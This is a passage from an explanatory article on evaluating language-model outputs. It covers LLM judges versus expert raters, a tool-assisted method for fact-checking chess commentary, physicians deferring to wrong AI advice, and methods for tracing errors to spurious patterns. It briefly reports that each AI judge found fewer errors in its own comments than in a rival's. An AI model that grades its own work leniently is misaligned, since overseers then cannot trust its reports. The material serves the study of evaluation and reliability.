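| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Expert and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Expert and GPT-4 acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay reader and GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Lay reader and GPT-4 acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay readers more than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences. GPT-4 often missed harmful or inaccurate advice that the experts had flagged, and it tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. Asking it to act as an expert changed agreement by only four percentage points.

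The study measured preferences, so it does not show what share of errors GPT-4 missed, and newer judges may do better. GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists about which answer was more accurate 80% of the time, but with the dietitians only 56% of the time. The researchers suggest that conflicting dietary advice and misinformation may make dietetics harder for models.

### Checking one claim at a time

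A judge that cannot tell whether a chess claim is true could look it up. *Hallucinations on the Board*, a study from August 2026, introduces a method called ACT-Eval that does this in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4 extracts the main ideas about each move from the notes of strong players. The researchers discard notes that contradict a chess engine, and human experts review the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 splits the comment under review into atomic claims (single checkable statements) and splits these further into sub-claims. Each claim includes the moves that lead up to it, because nobody can check "White can capture the bishop" without knowing when.
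3. GPT-5.4 judges the claims using more than 15 chess tools. These can list the squares a piece attacks, play out a sequence of moves or ask the engine Stockfish for an evaluation. The judge has to use at least one tool, and a claim counts as correct only if all its sub-claims are.
4. GPT-5.4 compares the claims with the experts' ideas to see how many of those ideas the comment covers.

In one example, a queen moves from b1 to e4. According to the comment, the move "centralizes the queen and creates a dual threat" by attacking a bishop on b4 and preparing to enter Black's position along the e column. The tools confirm that the queen moved to the centre, but they also show that it doesn't attack b4. The queen and bishop are on the same row, so another piece must stand between them, on c4 or d4. A pawn on e5 blocks the queen's path along the e column, so only the first of the three sub-claims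 is true. A reader who noticed that the queen and bishop shared a row could easily have believed the comment.

This procedure could also catch the false fork, because the tools would show that different pieces attack the king and the bishop. But the judge has a tool for pins and none specifically for forks, so it would have to compare the attackers itself and could take the same shortcut as the model it is checking.

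### Results on 325 moves

The researchers tested six models on 325 chess moves. They took 75 from a textbook, 50 from notes on the 2026 Candidates Tournament, and 200 from positions where a program predicted that people would be likely to make mistakes. Only the textbook and tournament moves had expert notes. The models received each move and its position in FEN notation, and had to explain the move to an intermediate player. Four of the models also wrote a second set of comments with access to chess tools.

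| Model | Wrong sub-claims, no tools | Wrong sub-claims, tools | Fully correct claims, no tools | Fully correct claims, tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 53.9% | 59.4% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
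| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 40.5% | 57.1% | 30.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | – | 24.7% | – | 16.0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | 22.0% | – | 13.9% | – |

Tools more than halved GPT-5.4's share of wrong sub-claims, but its share of fully correct claims rose by only 5.5 points. Gemini's share of fully correct claims did not rise. This can happen when a claim has several errors and tools remove only some of them. If the comment on the queen move had left out the attack on b4 but kept the threat along the e column, it would have had fewer wrong sub-claims but would still have been false. For a reader who wants to know whether a statement is true, tools therefore helped less than you would expect from the first two columns, except with DeepSeek.

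The judge and the models writing the comments also had the same kinds of tools, so the improvement may be greatest for the kinds of claims ACT-Eval can check. The error rates also exclude purely strategic claims.

The two Qwen models wrote their comments without a chain of reasoning. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B failed to produce a comment for 46 of 50 trial positions, usually because it reached its output limit first. In one printed example, Qwen3-32B reached the limit while still trying to work out a single row of the board from the FEN.

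The researchers also checked whether comments recognised bad moves. They converted Stockfish's evaluation c, in hundredths of a pawn, into an estimated percentage chance of winning:

W = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1).

A move counted as bad if it lowered W by more than 20 points. Losing a knight, worth about three pawns, in a level position lowers W from 50 to about 25, so it counts as bad. For a player who is ten pawns ahead, the same loss lowers W only from about 98 to 93, so the move still counts as good.

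Of 265 moves, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but only five of those were bad. Picking 39 at random would have found about six. With tools, it identified all 41 and wrongly criticised two others. Since the tools included the engine's verdict, this mainly shows that GPT-5.4 can report that verdict accurately.

Gemini with tools covered the most expert ideas, at 60.9%. A comment can be true and still miss the point of a move. In one position, Black's queen gives check from h4 and White's king has to go to g1. Black's rook then takes a bishop on g2 with check, which opens a diagonal from Black's queen to White's undefended queen. One comment explained this discovered attack. Another praised the queen's check at length and had no clear factual errors, but never mentioned the rook move that wins White's queen.

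After the models received tools, their remaining errors were mostly tactical. They rarely put a piece on the wrong square, but they misjudged whether an idea worked, overlooked the opponent's defences or invented forced sequences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 date from March and April 2026. Their developers have since released newer models that the study does not cover, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which Clarke and colleagues tested on causal questions. The study's error rates may therefore be too high for current models.

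### How the reviewers compare

The researchers scored 500 comments with both ACT-Eval and GCC-Eval. According to ACT-Eval, at least half the sub-claims were wrong in 264 of them. GCC-Eval still gave 39.8% of those 264 at least 4 out of 5 for relevance and 25.0% at least 4 for completeness. One comment scored 4.9 even though two of its three main claims contained errors.

A false statement can be relevant to a move, so a high relevance score for a false comment is not always a mistake by GCC-Eval's own standard. But Kim and colleagues suggest using the scores to train commentary models, which would reward a model for many comments that are mostly false.

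To find out how much the tools help a judge, the researchers used 29 claims that all four players in a separate study had confidently marked as wrong. GPT-5.4 missed 14 of these errors (48%) without tools and 6 (21%) with them. The sample is small, and the judge probably misses a larger share of subtle errors, because these were clear enough for all four players to agree on.

The four players had ratings between 1800 and 2200 on the chess website Lichess. They checked 50 claims with engine analysis, without seeing that the judge had rejected 35 of them and accepted 15. Depending on the player, they agreed with 83–94% of the judge's rejections but only 14–57% of its approvals. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a player's "mostly correct" as incorrect. Still, the judge's approvals are much less reliable than its rejections, so the error rates in the table are probably too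 low.

Pairs of players gave the same verdict on 73% to 91% of the claims. The judge agreed with individual players 69% to 83% of the time, so it was nearly as close to them as they were to each other. However, Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement within a group, was only 0.285. Kappa compares the observed agreement P with the agreement Pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The sampling made a low value likely, because the judge had rejected 70% of the sampled claims and the players rejected many of the others too. When most answers are "incorrect", people often agree by chance.

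Suppose the players reject 80% of the claims and two players agree 77% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is (0.77 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.28. If they rejected half of the claims and still agreed 77% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.54. The players may therefore have agreed fairly often despite the low kappa, although they might have agreed less often on a balanced set of claims.

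The judge sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from correct information. According to one comment, White could not prevent a black knight from reaching b4. GPT-5.4 tried several replies for White, found that the knight could still go to b4, and rejected the claim, although this was evidence for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tried as a second judge, tested the pawn move a3 and found that it would seriously weaken White's position. It accepted the claim, because players say "cannot prevent" when every way of preventing something does too much damage.

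Each judge also found fewer errors in its own comments than the other judge did. GPT-5.4 found errors in 9.5% of the sub-claims in its own comments, while Gemini found errors in 12.8% of the same sub-claims. In Gemini's comments, GPT-5.4 found errors in 7.5% of sub-claims and Gemini in 3.2%. This difference could reflect a bias towards their own comments, but the researchers also found cases in which GPT-5.4 had accepted false claims or rejected true ones. Both judges ranked Gemini's comments as the most accurate.

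### Whether physicians notice wrong advice

Medicine has no software that can check a model's answer the way Stockfish checks a chess move, so the job often falls to the physician using the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a model's answer with excerpts from the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

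Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or the model was right at first, but not both.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
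| Model wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the model was wrong, physicians who had the right answer usually abandoned it if a source seemed to support the model, but nearly always kept it if no source did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing sources at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to find a source convincing and to change their answer.

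A randomised trial gives better evidence that wrong advice causes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw deliberate errors in three of the six. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without advice, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

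In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That total includes assessments in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, which makes the problem look much smaller. By a similar calculation, the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues replaced a right answer in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. A low overall rate can therefore hide frequent deference in the cases where the reviewer is needed to catch an error.

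A poor answer may influence experts even when they notice it is poor. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a model's biased answers worse ratings, but their own answers often failed to improve or got worse after they read the biased ones. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The estimates are too uncertain to tell how large this effect was.

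*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls it plausible that fluent writing makes physicians more deferential, but found no study that had tested this directly. Physicians can also defer when there is no fluent text. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

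The source of the advice may not matter much either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and others in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

### Cost, disagreement and stronger machines

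Expert review is expensive. Kim and colleagues' five players each spent about four hours rating 250 comments and received the equivalent of $73, so all five ratings of a comment cost about $1.50. Szymanski and colleagues gave each expert a $75 gift card for 25 questions. With ten experts per field, that is $30 per question, and they limited their study to two fields because of the cost. They suggest letting a model judge eliminate the worst systems so that experts review only the best ones. This saves money, but if the judge gives higher scores to fluent and detailed answers, as lay readers may, it could eliminate a system that writes plainly and makes fewer errors.

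Experts also disagree, though less about facts than about quality. Among Kim and colleagues' players, agreement (kappa) was 0.54 for correctness and between 0.18 and 0.24 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. This is a reason to ask experts about individual claims rather than which text is better, the question Lee and colleagues asked their online judges.

In some fields, such as chess, software is better than expert reviewers at finding errors. A good chess player can see which piece attacks the king but may need an engine to find out whether a sacrifice works. Most errors that remain after models receive tools are of this second kind, so players who review them without an engine are likely to miss some. Even with an engine, it is not always clear whether a move is bad. ACT-Eval left 60 borderline moves out of its test of whether comments recognise bad moves, because human annotators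 often disagree with the engine about such moves, sometimes for good practical reasons.

ACT-Eval was tested only on chess, but it is proposed as a possible template for other fields where software can settle some of the facts and experts can supply the rest. Without such software, a reviewer who disagrees with a model has no quick way to find out who is right. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at first in 219 decisions, and the model was right in 171 of them. A physician who always followed the model in those cases would have been right far more often than one who never did, but would have caught none of the model's 48 errors.

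## How an error is traced to a spurious pattern

Chess software can show that 29...Bf1+ was not a fork, but not why the 2022 model called it one. The cause determines which other comments will be wrong and how to correct them. If the model counts new attacks, it will mislabel many discovered attacks, and training it on more examples of them might help. If it writes "fork" at a certain rate whatever the position, it could make the error after any move, and training on more discovered attacks would do little.

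### Four explanations of the false fork

The model wrote "This check forks the king and the bishop" when its input carried the tag "excellent". At least four learned habits could have produced this sentence:

- The model writes "fork" when a move creates two new attacks, as Lee and colleagues suspected.
- It writes "fork" at a certain rate after any move, because players on the website use the word often.
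- It tends to continue the words "This check" with "forks the king", because players often describe forks that way.
- The tag "excellent" calls for praise, and a fork is a common reason to praise a move.

The version of the model that had no information about the game produced the comment "Forking my king and rook", which gives some support to the second explanation. But this doesn't show that the board had no influence on the full model.

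Other comments on 29...Bf1+ fit the fourth explanation. The version given the moves, pieces and attacks but no tags wrote "Black throws in a check." The full model, when asked to describe the move without judging it, wrote "No need to take the bishop immediately." The word "fork" appeared only when the input included the verdict "excellent". But these are single comments, and the model did not mention a fork after any of the other three moves with that tag.

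Of the twelve moves that Lee and colleagues printed, only 29...Bf1+ creates attacks by two different pieces. It is also the only check, so the twelve moves are not enough to separate the effects of these two features.

### A proposed experiment

The following experiment, which is a proposal, would separate the four explanations. Researchers would collect a few hundred positions of each of these kinds, all with the tag "excellent":

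1. One piece newly attacks the king and a bishop, which is a fork.
2. One piece newly attacks the king and a different piece newly attacks a bishop, as after 29...Bf1+.
3. Two pieces newly attack the king, which players call a double check.
4. One piece newly attacks the king, and the move creates no other attack.

For each position, the researchers would give the model the opening words "This check" and compute the probability that the next word is "forks". Lee and colleagues used the same technique to find where their model placed the pieces. The researchers would then repeat the test with the opening "This move", and again with the tag "good", neither of which changes the position.

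The table shows what each explanation predicts for the probability of "forks". The last row describes a model that uses the intended concept.

| Explanation | One piece, two targets | Two pieces, two targets | Two pieces, one target | One piece, one target | Opening "This move" | Tag "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of new attacks | high | high | high | low | little change | little change |
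| Frequency of the word | equal | equal | equal | equal | little change | little change |
| Habit after "check" | equal | equal | equal | equal | lower | little change |
| Tag "excellent" | equal | equal | equal | equal | little change | lower |
| Intended concept | high | low | low | low | little change | little change |

More than one explanation could be right. Suppose the average probabilities for the four kinds of position were 30%, 24%, 23% and 6%. A second attack would then add about 18 percentage points, and having both attacks come from one piece would add only 6 more. This model would rely mostly on the number of attacks and partly on the concept. If the tag "good" halved all four figures, the tag would matter too.

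The researchers would also have to control for attacks that existed before the move. In the original position, Black's queen already attacked two pawns, so a model with the right definition of a fork could have found that double attack in the attack list and applied the word "fork" to the wrong pieces. The main test should therefore use positions where no piece already attacks two others, and a separate group of positions should include such double attacks to measure their effect.

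The targets should also be similar in value and equally well protected.

### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

The forks and discovered checks form a small contrast set, a group of test cases that differ slightly but have different right answers. Gardner and others described the method in a 2020 paper, in which people wrote the altered cases by hand. A model that gives the same answer to both versions has not used the property that distinguishes them, but the test doesn't identify what the model used instead. If the model were equally likely to write "forks" after a fork and after a discovered check, any of the four explanations could still be right.

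A counterfactual edit, as used here, removes the suspected pattern and leaves the right answer unchanged. For example, researchers could take White's bishop off e2 before 29...Bf1+, so that the move creates only one new attack. The move isn't a fork in either version. If the probability of "forks" fell, something the edit removed had been raising it.

The second attack need not be the cause, because the edit also leaves White with one fewer bishop. A control edit could remove the bishop on b2, which Black does not attack. Either edit would also make the piece list inconsistent with the move history in the input. Positions from real games avoid this problem, but they differ from each other in more ways than an original position and its edited copy do.

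### From a list of suspects to a cause

Researchers have to suspect a pattern before they can edit it out. *UNMASK* automates both steps for programs that classify text. On MultiNLI, the collection of premises and hypotheses, it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
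2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o corrected it where necessary. After the removal of faulty and duplicate patterns, 172 remained.
3. A program ran all 172 on the examples and looked for patterns that were associated with a label. It repeated the test on examples it had set aside and kept the ten best patterns.
4. GPT-4o edited examples to remove a pattern but keep the right label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without knowing what it was supposed to be.
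5. The trained classifier then labelled both versions, and the program computed the change in the probability of the label that goes with the pattern:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

A pattern counted as a cause if removing it lowered this probability by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. All ten patterns had already passed a simpler comparison of label rates. Nine met this standard when edited out of the inputs for BERT, and six did for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining.

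The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so a value of 1 means no association. The changes in probability are for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal | Edited examples | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | 106 | both |
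| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | 421 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | 93 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | 78 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | 27 | neither |

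The pattern in the last row has the strongest association with a label but failed the causal test. The researchers take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a pattern that correlates strongly with a label. However, the average change was nearly as large as for negation, which passed with 421 examples. The pattern in the last row had only 27, which gave the test about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The fourth row is better evidence for the researchers' claim, because removing that pattern had almost no effect on RoBERTa in 78 examples.

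One person reviewed 100 accepted edits, 50 from MultiNLI and 50 from a collection of online comments. The original label was still correct in 94, and the pattern was gone in 98. These rates are high enough to trust the larger effects, but an edit often removed several patterns at once, so the changes in the table are upper limits on what each pattern contributes. The method also misses any pattern that a line of code cannot detect, such as a writer's style.

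### When a cause is not spurious

An edit can show that a model depends on a pattern, but not that the pattern is spurious. *UNMASK* also examined classifiers that decide whether online comments are toxic. It found ten patterns, including mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, and the edits confirmed that both models depended on all ten. A classifier that treats a mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity is using a spurious pattern. But removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points in BERT. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier should respond to them.

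In film reviews, words such as "stupid" and "excellent" also correlated strongly with the verdict, but removing them hardly changed BERT's answers, and none of the 13 patterns the researchers tested passed their test. They had expected this because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. A simpler explanation is that the edits had to leave an unfavourable review unfavourable, so other critical words remained, and BERT may rely heavily on critical words without depending on any particular one.

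The same caution applies to the fork, because a model with the right concept would also stop writing "fork" if an edit removed one of the two attacks in a real fork.

Correcting a suspected shortcut is a further test because any errors it caused should become rarer. The researchers used the ten toxicity patterns to divide training comments into groups, then retrained the last layer of each classifier on equal numbers from each group. For BERT, they left out one pattern that had failed a stricter test on its own. BERT's accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that an earlier study achieved with groups people had labelled by hand. On HANS, the test for the word-overlap shortcut, the best correction raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, so the patterns account for some of its errors there. Many errors remained, perhaps because the correction was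 incomplete or because they have other causes.

### Removing a feature from the model's activations

Edits to the text leave open where in the model the pattern has its effect. Researchers can instead look for the pattern in the activations and remove it there. If the activations x carry information about the pattern along a direction u of length 1, the simplest way to remove it is

x′ = x − (u · x)u.

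The dot product u · x measures how much of the activations x lies along the direction u, and the subtraction sets this amount to zero. If the model then stops making the error and otherwise behaves as before, this is strong evidence that the error depended on the information along u.

The second condition is hard to meet. *UNMASK* tested LEACE, a removal method of this type, on the patterns it had confirmed. BERT's accuracy on the scattered-word counterexamples in HANS rose from 9.5% to 50.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs dropped by about 15 percentage points. It also recognised only 72.2% of the entailed pairs in HANS, compared with over 97% for the other methods. The gain on the counterexamples probably came in part from BERT answering "entailment" less often in general.

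Removing the sentiment words' directions from the film-review classifier lowered its accuracy even more, from 92.1% to 72.2%. The activations along those directions evidently carried information that the task needs.

A commentary model would pose the same difficulty. Deleting all information about the number of new attacks might stop the model from reporting the false fork, but it would probably also stop it from recognising real ones. Changing only the recorded attacker, as proposed earlier, would be a narrower intervention.

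### Whether the model's confidence gives the error away

All these methods take work, so it would help if a model were less confident when it relied on a shortcut. Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens, using their 20,000 invented people. An attribute such as birth city took the typical value for the person's surname with probability ρ, and was otherwise random.

The researchers created questions without a right answer by changing the middle names of people in the training data and asking the model where these new people were born. A detector had to separate the model's answers about them from its answers about real members of the dataset. The researchers tried detectors based on perplexity and entropy, which measure the model's uncertainty, and on attention scores, which measure how it weights earlier parts of the text. They also tried linear probes meant to detect signs of a false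 answer.

Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0 but got much worse as ρ increased, and at 0.9 most were no longer reasonably precise. The probes also got worse, even though the researchers used the layer that had worked best on the training set. They found the same decline in an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model after training it further on the invented people.

A calculation shows why. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. For a person it has never encountered, a well-trained model should give the typical city a probability of

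ρ + (1 − ρ) / 100.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the typical city | 1% | 90.1% |
| Entropy of the answer | 4.61 | 0.78 |
| Expected number of typical answers in ten attempts | 0.1 | 9 |

The model's entropy is close to zero for someone whose birthplace it has memorised. At ρ = 0, entropy is much higher for unknown people, and a detector can use this gap. At ρ = 0.9, most of the gap is gone, and the model mostly gives the same answer when asked repeatedly about an unknown person.

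If new people followed the same distribution, 90.1% of those with that surname would come from the typical city, so the model is not overconfident in the usual sense. It gets the others wrong because nothing in the question distinguishes them. In the invented chess data, a model that counts attacks likewise gives "fork" a probability of 0.9 for all 1,000 positions, so a filter that rejected answers with a probability below 0.8 would let through all 100 errors.

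Wang and colleagues also prove this result for a simple classifier. In part of their artificial data, 99% of the labels are +1 and 1% are −1, so the average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They show that, with enough data, the classifier's output for this part approaches 0.98, even for cases it has never seen. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 would then accept these answers. A classifier that only memorised its training cases would be easy to check, but it would learn nothing about new cases. The proof covers a type of regression that approximates extremely wide neural networks, so it is only an analogy for the language models in use.

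Detection by perplexity also fell from near-perfect to very poor as the researchers strengthened a link between the wording of a question and a person's profession. Shaib and colleagues had shown, in an experiment with sentence structure, that models learn such links.

The researchers also claim that larger models have the same problem. They base this on the models they trained to answer "I don't know", which had 100 million to about 1 billion parameters. Performance still declined as ρ rose, even in the larger of these models. All of them are small by current standards, so the result does not show whether the same holds for the largest ones.

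### Co-occurrence in real models

Outside the laboratory nobody knows ρ. The stand-in that Wang and colleagues computed from Wikipedia, for a thing named in the question and one named in the answer, is

J = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one.

Kang and Choi wrote about the impact of co-occurrence on language models' factual knowledge in 2023, and a 2024 paper is titled *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*.

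For two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, every detector became less accurate as J rose. On the 20% of questions with the highest J, most detectors did barely better than chance.

In one case, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the link between the profession and the wrong society.

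This explanation is plausible, but it has the same gap as the one for the false fork. Adve's own name also has a higher J with the wrong society (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the profession may not have been responsible. The researchers could test this with a counterfactual edit that removes "computer scientist" from the question. If the model still gave the wrong answer, the term was not necessary for the error.

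Confidence is also of limited use in tracing the false fork. If the model repeated the error each time it commented on 29...Bf1+, a random slip would be an unlikely explanation, but the repetition would not show whether the model was responding to the two attacks, the word "check" or the tag.
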